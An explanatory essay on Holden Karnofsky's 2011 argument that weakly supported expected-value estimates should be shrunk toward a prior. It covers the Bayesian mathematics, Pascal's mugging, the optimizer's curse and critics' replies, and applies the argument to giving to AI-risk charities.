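# Adjusting Expected-Value Estimates for Weak Evidence, and What It Means for Giving to AI Risk Work

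## The question and the people who raised it

Donors who want their money to do as much good as possible often compare charities by estimating the good each one does per dollar. Some of these estimates rest on measured results, while others come from multiplying several guesses together. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the weaker the evidence behind an estimate, the further donors should adjust it toward what they would have expected without it. The argument matters especially for charities that try to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because multiplying a rough probability by the value of saving the whole species can make such a charity look better than any other.

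### A vaccine charity and an AI charity

In 2010 a reader of GiveWell's blog could have given to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines in the developing world. GiveWell estimated that averting one infant death through VillageReach cost about $545. Amodei used this figure when deciding where to donate $10,000, as he describes in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*. Much of the process linking a donation to its effect on children could be checked. VillageReach tracked deliveries by phone, helped power the refrigerators that keep vaccines cold, and measured changes in vaccination rates against controls.

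The same reader could have given to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity that wanted to lower the risks from machines far more capable than people. It worked on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A donor had much less to inspect here, because success would mean that a future disaster didn't happen, and nobody can count disasters that were avoided.

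To compare the two on paper, a donor needs to estimate the expected value of each, which is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10, even though it pays either $1,000 or nothing.

A donor who gives $10,000 a year for forty years gives $400,000 in all. At $545 per death averted, VillageReach would use that money to avert about 730 infant deaths. For the AI charity, the donor has to guess a probability. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who joined the discussion under GiveWell's post *Singularity Summit* in August 2010, found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion. About 7 billion people were alive at the time, so that reduction would save 7 lives in expectation, about a hundredth as many as giving to VillageReach.

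The result flips when the donor also counts people who have not been born. Suppose that 10^16 people (ten million billion) will live in the future if humanity survives. One billionth of that is 10 million expected lives, roughly 14,000 times what VillageReach offers. If the donor then allows a 99.99% chance that this reasoning is worthless, 1,000 expected lives remain and the AI charity is still ahead. With 10^20 future people instead, it leads by a factor of 14,000 even after the discount. The donor can keep raising the estimate of the future population, but no discovery about vaccine refrigerators will ever raise the estimate for VillageReach by as much.

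Nobody measured the one in a billion, so a prior matters here. A prior is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it, expressed as a probability distribution (the possible values, and how likely each one is). The posterior is their belief after taking the estimate into account, and Bayes's rule is the theorem for getting from the prior to the posterior. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a new restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the older one. They already believe that very few restaurants deserve five stars, and 3 reviews are too few to shift that belief much, while 200 shift it a lot.

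In Karnofsky's view, the donor with the $400,000 has skipped this step. The donor already has some idea of how much good that amount usually does, and this should count heavily against a guess of 10 million lives. Karnofsky had a formula for how much weight to give it, based on how uncertain the guess is.

### Explicit expected value

Karnofsky called the practice he opposed "explicit expected value", or EEV. Someone who follows it ranks options by a written-out estimate alone, without correcting for how unreliable the estimate is. He reconstructed the typical reasoning as follows. A dollar spent on some program does an amount of good V. The estimate of V is very rough, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, so V can be used as the expected value. The charity may run the program badly, but even if it wastes 75% of its money, a quarter of V is still excellent.

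His first example came from a 2010 exchange with Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities. They were discussing Deworm the World, which supports programs that treat people for parasitic worms. Crouch noted that the charity spent about 74% of its money on technical assistance and on expanding deworming programs in Kenya and India, and suggested assuming, though it was very unlikely, that it wasted the rest. A standard reference work estimated that deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (one lost year of healthy life) averted. Dividing by 0.74 gives $4.60, still far less than the same work's figures for mosquito nets or condom distribution. Crouch concluded that those programs alone justified recommending the charity, even with questions about its advocacy unanswered.

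The allowance for waste covers only the charity's spending. It does not correct for errors in the $3.40 figure itself, and if that figure is badly wrong, so is the answer. This was a practical concern. In November 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported that the organisation's own checks had found major problems in a prominent source of such figures for aid programs.

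Karnofsky also cited the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, a website whose rough calculations put political advocacy for foreign aid at between 8 and 22 times as good an investment as VillageReach. He mentioned numerous people who had told him that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best ones to support. They held that humanity's survival would be worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough to make these charities the best choice. The calculation with 10^16 future people is a version of their argument.

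Before offering any mathematics he listed ways in which EEV fails a test of common sense. Suppose a man can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and at the same moment makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. EEV seems to tell him to leave the child and fund the research. If most donors gave this way, charities would have every reason to announce that they work on whatever has the highest theoretical value, and to disclose nothing that might show they achieve less. And donors who had settled on some action with a spectacular estimate would find it hard to justify paying for a sceptical look at it, although a spectacular estimate built on thin information needs that look more than most. (A defender of expected value can answer some of this, because an investigation that might redirect the money has an expected value too. The drowning child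 is harder to explain away.)

Karnofsky shared the aim of maximising expected good but objected to treating a rough formula as a measurement of it. He said that he trusted these intuitions more than the formal framework that followed, and that he would probably go on opposing EEV even if the framework turned out to be flawed. Criticism of the mathematics therefore doesn't answer his intuitive objections, such as the example of the drowning child.

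### Pascal's mugging

The most extreme case on Karnofsky's list is Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, put forward in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but for any fixed probability above zero that it is real, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that refusing has a hugely negative expected value. Someone who acts on expected value alone has to pay, and has to pay the next stranger as well. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

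Nearly everyone agrees that handing over the money is absurd. People disagree about which real decisions resemble the mugging. Karnofsky and his readers argued about this under the *Singularity Summit* post, a year before he published his general argument. One reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether any charity that helps people alive today could begin to match one that achieves even a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's point, taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. It bothered him that most of the arguments he heard would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people carrying them out.

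Beckstead replied that a tiny chance of making a difference does not make something a mugging. In some American swing states, a single vote has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, and no one thinks voters are being mugged. Karnofsky agreed about small probabilities. He wrote that if he had high confidence in the numbers, he would give money to remove a risk of one in a billion that a billion people would die early. By a mugging he meant a situation in which he had no sense of the probability, except that it seemed very low, and was supposed to act anyway because the stakes were so large.

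Beckstead then tried to set a lower bound on the probability. A person may have no idea how likely the copper market is to do really well in thirty years and still be sure that the chance is better than one in a thousand. He suggested that donors might be similarly sure that certain existential risks, and the effect of work against them, exceed some low threshold. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. He added that someone who was confident of a chance above 0.01% would be right to reach a different conclusion. By the end of August 2010, the two had traced their disagreement to whether anyone had grounds for a lower bound.

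Karnofsky reposted his argument, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky commented that he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop using arguments from a small probability of a large impact. He thought that machines smarter than people had a large probability of an extremely large impact, and that a sane civilisation would spend at least $10 million a year on making them safe. If he was right about AI, Pascal's Mugging was irrelevant to it. Another commenter immediately asked what followed for people who did think the institute's chance of success was small. Those people still needed an answer to Karnofsky's argument.

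### GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and Anthropic

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them, and its recommendations now direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. GiveWell later formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to look for more speculative giving opportunities. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Since 2015 it has been among the largest funders of work on AI risk, a field with little of the strong evidence that GiveWell is known for demanding.

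The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and he defended that judgement at length in a 2012 critique.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics of the 2011 argument at GiveWell's request, was a physics graduate student at Princeton and a GiveWell donor when he wrote about his $10,000 gift to VillageReach. His reasoning then already leaned towards that argument. By his own values, he judged that Stop TB, which gives governments funds for tuberculosis treatment, was two or three times as cost-effective as VillageReach. But its drugs had to pass through several layers of government, he could not see the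 whole process, and he assumed that complex undertakings go wrong by default. He thought VillageReach's short chain of steps slightly outweighed Stop TB's better estimate, and his wish to reward careful execution settled the choice. Amodei moved into AI in 2014, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and was working on its risks by 2016. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), he and six other former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. He is its chief executive.

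Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too. He led Open Philanthropy for years, first as chief executive and then as co-chief executive, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page lists him as a Member of Technical Staff. In February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had led the rewriting of the company's policy for handling the risks of more capable models. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and the Carnegie Endowment, where he was a visiting scholar, discloses that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are relevant to how much weight to give his later judgements about AI. They don't affect the 2011 argument, which he made ten years before Anthropic existed and which anyone can check.

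In June 2010, Amodei described his donation on GiveWell's blog, and Karnofsky gave his first view of the Singularity Institute there. Karnofsky published his argument about expected-value estimates on 18 August 2011 and his critique of the institute in May 2012. The institute became MIRI in January 2013. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to the 2011 argument, appeared on LessWrong that March. In 2014, Karnofsky published a second essay, on weighing several perspectives at once, and the partnership with Good Ventures took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, and in 2016 it made that work a priority and awarded MIRI a grant.

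## How an uncertain estimate is shrunk toward a prior

The choice between the restaurant with 3 five-star reviews and the one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 has a numerical answer, once someone decides how strongly to assume that an unknown restaurant is ordinary. Every website that ranks things by customer reviews has to decide this somehow. Yelp, the restaurant site in Karnofsky's example, did not disclose its method, so in his 2011 post for GiveWell he borrowed the formula of BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers score beers out of five:

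weighted rank = (v/(v + m)) × R + (m/(v + m)) × C

R is the average of a beer's reviews, and v is the number of reviews. C is the average across the whole list, which was 3.66 at the time, and m is a number BeerAdvocate chose, which was then 10. The effect is the same as giving every beer ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 and averaging them with the real ones.

Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score (3/13) × 5 + (10/13) × 3.66 = 3.97, and the older one would score (200/210) × 4.75 + (10/210) × 3.66 = 4.70. The new restaurant would need a total of 35 reviews, all five-star, to overtake the older one.

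BeerAdvocate gave no reason for setting m at 10 instead of 1 or 100, and Karnofsky did not see what could justify the choice. The older of the two restaurants ranks higher either way, by 4.74 to 4.67 when m is 1 and by 4.39 to 3.70 when m is 100. But the choice can change other rankings a lot. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger m, and that when the site lowered it, little-known beers with high scores replaced the mainstream ones at the top of the list. RateBeer, another beer site, uses the same formula but pulls scores toward 2.75, which its *Bayesian Formula* page describes as the midpoint of the scale.

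A charity evaluator is in a worse position than either site because nobody has a list of what charities really achieve per dollar, whereas BeerAdvocate knows the average score of its beers. It also isn't clear whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with all altruistic spending.

### The normal model

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky needed another way to express how much weight an estimate should get. He assumed that the prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Amodei worked out the implications of these assumptions.

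It helps to measure the good a donation does in standard deviations of the prior, with the average donation at zero. Zero then means ordinary, not useless, and 1 means better than about 84% of charities. The donor's prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which statisticians write as N(0,1). Someone now hands the donor an estimate X, whose error has standard deviation s. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value t by the probability of getting the estimate X if t were the truth:

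exp(−t²/2) × exp(−(X − t)²/(2s²))

Collecting the terms that contain t gives an exponent of −½[t²(1 + 1/s²) − 2tX/s²], plus a constant. That is another bell curve, and its centre is at

posterior mean = (X/s²)/(1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The beer formula is a special case in which m is the variance of drinkers' scores for a single beer divided by the variance of true quality across beers. Setting m to 10 amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of scores for one beer is about three times the standard deviation of true quality across beers.

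Karnofsky illustrated the formula with an estimate ten standard deviations above average, changing only its error, s. When s = 0.1, the donor should expect 9.9 and can take the estimate almost literally. When s = 1, the estimate is as precise as the prior, and the donor should expect 10/2 = 5. When s = 10, the donor should expect 10/101, or about 0.1. The range within one standard deviation of the estimate is then 0 to 20, so the estimate is quite compatible with an ordinary charity and hardly changes the donor's mind.

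Toby Ord, a philosopher and a founder of Giving What We Can, offered a more familiar case in the comments. If a person scores 150 on an IQ test, the best forecast for a second test is below 150, because people's scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose true scores vary by that much and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The first score then gets 225/(225 + 25), or nine tenths, of the weight, and the forecast is 145. If the error's standard deviation were 15 points, the forecast would be 125.

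### When the error grows with the claim

In these examples X stays fixed while s varies. For back-of-the-envelope estimates Karnofsky thought the two would rise together. Someone who multiplies several guesses and arrives at an enormous number has usually also arrived at an enormous margin of error, and the right figure "could easily be 0 or 2X". He therefore set s equal to X, which turns the posterior mean into

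X/(1 + X²)

An estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.4 after the adjustment, and an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5. The adjusted value then falls to 0.4 for an estimate of 2, about 0.1 for 10, and about 0.001 for 1,000. The slope of the curve, (1 − X²)/(1 + X²)², is positive below X = 1, zero at X = 1, and negative above it, so the adjusted value never exceeds half a standard deviation. Past the peak, a larger claim gets a smaller adjusted value because the claim grows in proportion to X, while the divisor grows with the square of X.

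Karnofsky proposed this adjustment as an answer to Pascal's Mugging. In his view, a stranger who threatens to harm one person unless he gets $10 deserves more attention than one who threatens to harm 100, and one who threatens to harm an unimaginably large number deserves the least. If the estimate's error grows in proportion to the number of threatened victims, raising that number soon lowers the adjusted estimate of the harm that paying would prevent.

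The donor weighing the AI charity conceded a 99.99% chance that the reasoning was worthless. Karnofsky held that this discount, though it sounds very cautious, is far too small. It keeps one ten-thousandth of any estimate, however large, while his model keeps 1/(1 + X²) of an estimate of X. The two discounts agree when X is about 100. When X is 1,000, the donor's discount leaves 0.1, about 100 times the 0.001 that Karnofsky's formula gives, and the gap grows without limit as X increases.

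The methods give very different results for the donor who counted 10^20 future people. A one-in-a-billion reduction in risk came to 10^11 expected lives. If, for illustration, one standard deviation of the donor's prior is the 730 deaths that VillageReach would avert with the same money, the estimate for the AI charity is about 140 million standard deviations above average. Cutting it by 99.99% leaves 10 million lives, whereas applying X/(1 + X²) leaves about five millionths of a life more than an average donation would save.

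Karnofsky also objected to multiplying estimates that seem too optimistic by 1%, 10% or 20%. The right reduction depends on how weak the estimate is, how firm the prior is, and how far apart the two are, and a round percentage reflects none of these. He also rejected the argument that a donor with no strong prior may take rough estimates more or less at face value. Anyone who has acted and seen the results has some idea of what actions usually achieve, and even a vague idea can outweigh a vaguer estimate.

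The 99.99% discount does describe a coherent belief, though, which is that the true value is almost certainly zero but has a one in ten thousand chance of being the full X. A normal prior rules that belief out in advance, because it gives a true value 100 standard deviations above average a probability of less than one in 10^2000. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a confident prior is justified. A log-normal or fat-tailed prior would give extreme values more probability.

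### Several estimates of the same charity

In November 2011 Karnofsky took the model further in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up post for GiveWell. He plotted the "final estimate", after adjustment, against the "initial estimate" that someone might scribble on an envelope. For a single rough estimate this is the curve that peaks at 0.5. Beckstead commented that he had not appreciated before that a wildly high estimate could be evidence against a charity. (Strictly, in this model it never takes the donor below the starting point of zero. It just counts for less than a modest estimate would.)

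Karnofsky then supposed that the donor makes K independent, equally rough estimates of the same charity, and that all of them equal X. Their average is still X, but its error falls to X/√K because independent errors partly cancel. Putting this error into the formula gives a final estimate of KX/(K + X²). As X grows, the final estimate still rises and then falls, but it now peaks at X = √K, where it equals √K/2.

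| Initial estimate X | 1 estimate | 4 independent estimates | 25 independent estimates | 100 independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

With one estimate, raising the claim from 1 to 100 lowers the charity's final value. With a hundred estimates, a claim of 10 gets a final value of 5, the highest in the table. Karnofsky concluded that donors should concentrate on quantifying their options if they have good information, and on getting better information if they don't.

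This supported a practice that GiveWell already had. Early in its history, GiveWell had hoped to measure results precisely, but it found most cost-effectiveness figures so rough that it began to use them only as a minimum bar. Among charities that cleared the bar, it looked for the strongest evidence rather than the highest figure. The bar makes sense in the model because the final estimate is always below X, so no amount of evidence can rescue a charity whose initial figure is too low. Karnofsky also allowed that a very high initial figure can be a reason to investigate further, but not a substitute for investigating.

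He compared GiveWell's work to investigative journalism. Its staff looked for places where a charity's account of itself might not match reality. Each check that the charity could have failed but passed is a bit like another estimate, though he thought it reduced the error by less than a fully independent estimate would.

Increasing K has this large an effect only when the estimates are independent, and independent estimates are hard to get. Karnofsky expected different formal estimates of the same charity to use the same background data and make the same simplifications, in which case they share the same errors. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of estimates leaves at least half the error variance of a single one. A hundred independent estimates of 10 justify a final value of 5, but a hundred estimates correlated in this way justify only about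 0.19, compared with 0.1 for a single estimate.

Karnofsky's comparison of bednets with deworming, in the comments on his August post, shows the kind of variety he wanted in evidence. Several randomised trials of bednets and several national campaigns had all found similar results. Many of those results were deaths averted, and people tend to record deaths. A major review of deworming trials had found mixed effects. Defenders of deworming replied that the review ignored the benefit to untreated children, but Karnofsky knew of only one randomised study that tried to measure this, in 75 schools in one part of Kenya. He also had a clear sense of what malaria does to a person, while the harm from worms seemed to show up only after several steps of statistical inference.

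The falling part of the curve depends on setting the error equal to the estimate, which readers challenged. Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With X/2, the curve still falls, but its peak moves to X = 2 and rises to 1, exactly as with four independent estimates. With the square root, the final estimate becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising but never exceeds 1. Karnofsky answered that his conclusion needs the error to rise in proportion to the claim. He thought this reasonable for rough estimates because it keeps the chance that the correct figure is zero or less constant.

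A month later, in the comments on GiveWell's follow-up post, another reader, Ron Noble, called the assumption extremely unrealistic. It seemed to him to mean that the more likely a donor thinks a charity is to be the best ever, the more likely the donor must also think it is to be the worst ever. Karnofsky replied that this was true of a normal distribution but not a log-normal one. He also conceded that strict proportion can't be exactly right, because it treats very small estimates as extremely precise. But he found the shape of the curve natural. He would have suspected a mistake at once if he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001.

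He also told Noble that anyone whose final estimate always rises with the initial one is exposed to the mugger. Ord's square-root version suggests otherwise. In it, the final estimate for a rough claim always rises with the initial one, but it never exceeds the estimate for a charity that solid evidence places two standard deviations above average. The argument for a minimum bar therefore doesn't depend on the model's more surprising result, that bigger claims count for less. It requires only a limit on how much a rough claim can count. Karnofsky presented the model as an illustration of his views, not a proof of them.

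### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many charities and picks the one with the highest estimate also tends to expect too much from it, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose two charities would each save 10 lives with a certain gift, and the donor's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 lives too high or 5 too low. A quarter of the time, both estimates are 5. The rest of the time, at least one is 15, and the donor picks a charity with that estimate. On average, the donor expects to save 12.5 lives but saves 10. The difference comes entirely from picking the higher estimate.

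Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of zero and every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by 0.85, and the best-looking of thirty by about 2.

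*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate (the favourite) tends to be overestimated. The best option is the one with the highest true value. The favourite's true value is no higher than the best option's, and its estimate is no lower, so the true value minus the estimate can't be greater for the favourite than for the best option. This difference averages zero for the best option, because which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. It must therefore average zero or less for the favourite, and it averages less than zero whenever the donor has some chance of choosing wrongly.

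The curse shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A simulation error in their original article made the disappointment look too small. For true values one standard deviation apart, the article put the disappointment at 0.22. Their *Correction to* the article (2007) raised it to 0.54, with a 73% chance of choosing the right option. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

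Their remedy is the shrinkage Karnofsky used, which combines each estimate with a prior by Bayes's rule and ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior is correct, the average disappointment is zero and the choices are, on average, at least as good as they would be without shrinkage. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves this. If the donor's prior is wider than the true distribution, some of the curse remains, and a very wide prior barely changes the estimates.

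The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes valuations too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates have the same error and the same prior, shrinkage moves them the same fraction of the way toward the prior and keeps their order. The donor would then give to the same charity but expect less from it. The order changes when some estimates are much noisier than others, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's article pointed out that this was Karnofsky's situation.

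Another commenter there gave an example of unequal errors. Someone offers you ten boxes of gold coins, each with a number on the lid. One lid reads 50 and is accurate. On the other nine, the person has added the roll of one 20-sided die to the true number of coins and subtracted the roll of another. These lids read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box marked 50 holds more than the one marked 60.

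A careful chooser could have avoided the mistake without opening any box. The nine numbers have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce one of 8.2, so almost none of the variation comes from the coins. Shrinking the 60 toward the average of the nine lids, in proportion to the dice's share of the variance, gives about 49, just below the accurate box. Karnofsky recommended checking charity estimates the same way, by asking how much of the difference between them is real and how much is probably error.

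Karnofsky's post does not mention the optimizer's curse directly, as Coverage Critic (2019) noted. Muehlhauser connected the two. He opened his article with Karnofsky facing a complex analysis that assigns astronomical value to reducing the risk from AI, asked whether Karnofsky's scepticism was justified, and concluded that some of it was. Two months later, Muehlhauser was the executive director of the Singularity Institute.

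Even so, picking the top estimate and holding a sceptical prior are separate reasons for caution. The curse arises only when a donor chooses from several charities, and it grows with their number. It would affect even a donor who admired every charity on the list. A sceptical prior applies even to a single claim. Nobody selected the mugger's claim from thirty others, so all of the shrinkage comes from what people know about strangers and five-dollar payments. An AI charity may call for caution on both counts, if a donor noticed it because its estimate was the highest of many and if that estimate also lies far outside ordinary experience. Shrinking every estimate toward a correct prior before ranking them corrects for both, so the donor doesn't need to subtract anything more for having picked the winner.

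### The goal and the method

The formula X/(1 + s²) is itself an expected value, calculated with the probabilities that the donor holds after seeing the estimate. Ord made this point the day after Karnofsky's post appeared. He thought the post had failed to separate the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the way people calculate expected values. He wrote that hardly anyone disputes the rule, provided that the calculation is correct, and he thought Karnofsky was right to criticise the use of unadjusted numbers. Another reader found the same distinction in the post and said he would have been less sceptical if it had come at the start. Karnofsky agreed that he had not argued against maximising expected value.

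Ord added that Giving What We Can had informally adjusted its estimates in this way since before its launch in 2009. Karnofsky doubted this, because the group's ranking of charities seemed to follow the raw figures in a standard reference work, and he knew of no analysis by the group of how far off those figures might be. He also quoted an earlier remark by Crouch that uncertainty counts against a program only if the donor dislikes risk or if the errors lean toward overestimates. The normal model contradicts this remark. Its errors are symmetrical around the truth and the donor is indifferent to risk, yet an estimate of 10 still shrinks to 5 or to 0.1, because given what the donor already knows, an estimate far above average is much more likely to be too high than too low.

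Ord replied that his group quoted raw numbers because it had no others, and that it told people they were rough. But he disagreed with part of Karnofsky's method. A paper Ord had co-written assumes a 90% chance that its own argument is flawed and finds that the argument still makes a large difference. Karnofsky saw this as another case of the 99.99% concession. Ord held that the paper's Bayesian reasoning was sound, and that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for such cases.

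Amodei thought that Ord's distinction, though correct, missed Karnofsky's main point. He took that point to be that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but writing down probabilities and payoffs is usually a poor way to pursue it because the calculations are too hard. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but impossible to carry out, and any attempt would give bad answers and little insight. Historians use larger concepts instead, and donors could do the same. Promoting the rule of law in a country works through small changes in what millions of people do and expect, so nobody can calculate its value, but a donor can still be fairly confident that it does a lot of good.

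He was also wary of the numbers themselves. Once people write down probabilities, he said, they are tempted to plug them into formulas even when they know they shouldn't, and they forget the caveats. He meant his own mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, and he did not expect anyone to use it to calculate a charity's true value. Karnofsky likewise could not imagine a reasonable formula that would include his reasons for preferring bednets, though each is relevant to the size of the error.

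The best reply to Amodei came from a commenter, Jonah S., who argued that the true values of different kinds of charity plausibly differ by many powers of ten and that intuition is notoriously bad at noticing this. A donor who relies on judgement alone could easily miss the only difference that matters, and he saw no way to find it without explicit calculation. Amodei answered that in practice the obstacle is often that a donor can do little about the problem. He considered biological warfare plainly an enormous danger, but in 2011 he thought it was too poorly understood, and probably too far off, for a private donor to do much about. If someone found a way to help, a rough calculation would be enough to justify it, and until then a detailed model would probably be wrong. He doubted that he would ever face a practical choice between an existential-risk charity and a poverty charity. He said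 the existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

Amodei's answer leaves the donor relying on judgement, which can also be biased. Karnofsky believed that his mind drew on far more experience than he could write down, and that formalising only the part he could name and justify would often make him less accurate than his gut. He admitted that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, and that a formula has the advantage that outsiders can check it. His solution was to state his intuition openly as an intuition and let other people argue with it. That works only if critics have evidence to cite, as they do with restaurant reviews. For a charity that works on a danger nobody has yet seen, they can only set one person's sense of what is plausible against another's, and the formula doesn't determine whose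 prior to use.

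## Whether the conclusion depends on the prior

Under the normal prior in Karnofsky's examples, before anyone looks at an estimate, a charity ten standard deviations above average is about 5 × 10^21 times less likely than an average one. A donor who starts with this prior will dismiss almost any claim about preventing extinction. Steven Kaas questioned the prior in his March 2013 reply on LessWrong. MIRI paid him to write the reply, which is a reason to check its reasoning closely. He said his assignment was to write up whichever synthesis of the existing criticisms he thought accurate, and Karnofsky gave him feedback.

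Kaas claimed that shrinkage can count a donor's prior twice. He also claimed that it turns a competent existential-risk charity from a good buy into a bad one only if the prior is extreme, meaning that it gives a live possibility an extremely small probability, and that nothing justifies such a prior. He thought his argument did not need the claim about double counting, and that the real dispute was over what could justify an extreme prior.

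He accepted the principle behind shrinkage and illustrated it with an imaginary charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". A donor thinks there are 4,999 chances in 10,000 that the invention will achieve nothing, 5,000 that it will achieve one unit of good, and 1 that it will achieve 100 units. The expected value is 0.51, nearly all of it from the one-unit outcome. The donor then gets a report of 100 from an analyst who finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The analyst is four times as likely to report 100 if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. The expected value rises only to 0.54, because the 100-unit outcome was so improbable to begin with.

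The result reverses if the extreme outcome is worth 100,000 units and its prior probability is still one in 10,000. The expected value is then 10.5 before the report and about 40 after it, and almost all of that comes from the extreme outcome. Shrinkage protects the donor only if an outcome's probability falls fast enough as its size increases.

### Counting the prior twice

Karnofsky's formula treats an estimate as a raw measurement. If a charity's true value is 3, many such estimates of it would average 3. But people often combine their evidence with a prior before they report an estimate. Suppose that an analyst and a donor share the prior N(0,1), and the analyst's raw evidence points to 10 with an error of 1. A sensible analyst averages the two and reports 5. If the donor mistakes that 5 for raw evidence and shrinks it again, the donor gets 2.5, when both of them should believe 5. Kaas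 quoted a commenter, Oscar Cunningham, for the general rule that you should adjust someone else's estimate only as far as your prior differs from theirs.

The guess that a lifetime of donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion may be an example of this. Someone who picks a number that small has probably already allowed for how rarely one donor changes history. An analyst who quietly drops any argument that looks too good to be true has also built part of a prior into the estimate.

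Karnofsky replied that he had never advocated discounting twice for the same reason. He would make some corrections inside the calculation, for instance if only a tenth of studies of a certain kind can be replicated. He would make others at the end, such as for how unlikely it is in general to have found the best available action. In principle this avoids double-counting, but a donor still has to ask which corrections an estimate already includes, and an analyst who worked from intuition may not know. Kaas thought an intuitive adjustment might well be better than none even if it double-counts a little, and that the choice of prior could matter far more.

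### Vaccines, smallpox and the charity doomsday argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had already given evidence against the normal prior in the comments on GiveWell's November 2011 post. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. A normal distribution puts about one charity in 30,000 more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 700 billion more than seven. Someone who held that prior could never believe that one charity was 100 times as good as another at the 90th percentile, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. They would have to deny, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution in farming did much more good than usual. They would also gain little from an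 evaluator like GiveWell, and could instead spread their money over every charity, like an index fund.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved. He had used one to keep the mathematics simple, and he thought a log-normal prior, which puts the bell curve on the logarithm of a charity's value, was quite defensible. A log-normal prior answers most of the objection about vaccines. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), about one charity in 1,900 is at least 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, so an evaluator could hope to find one, though they are rare.

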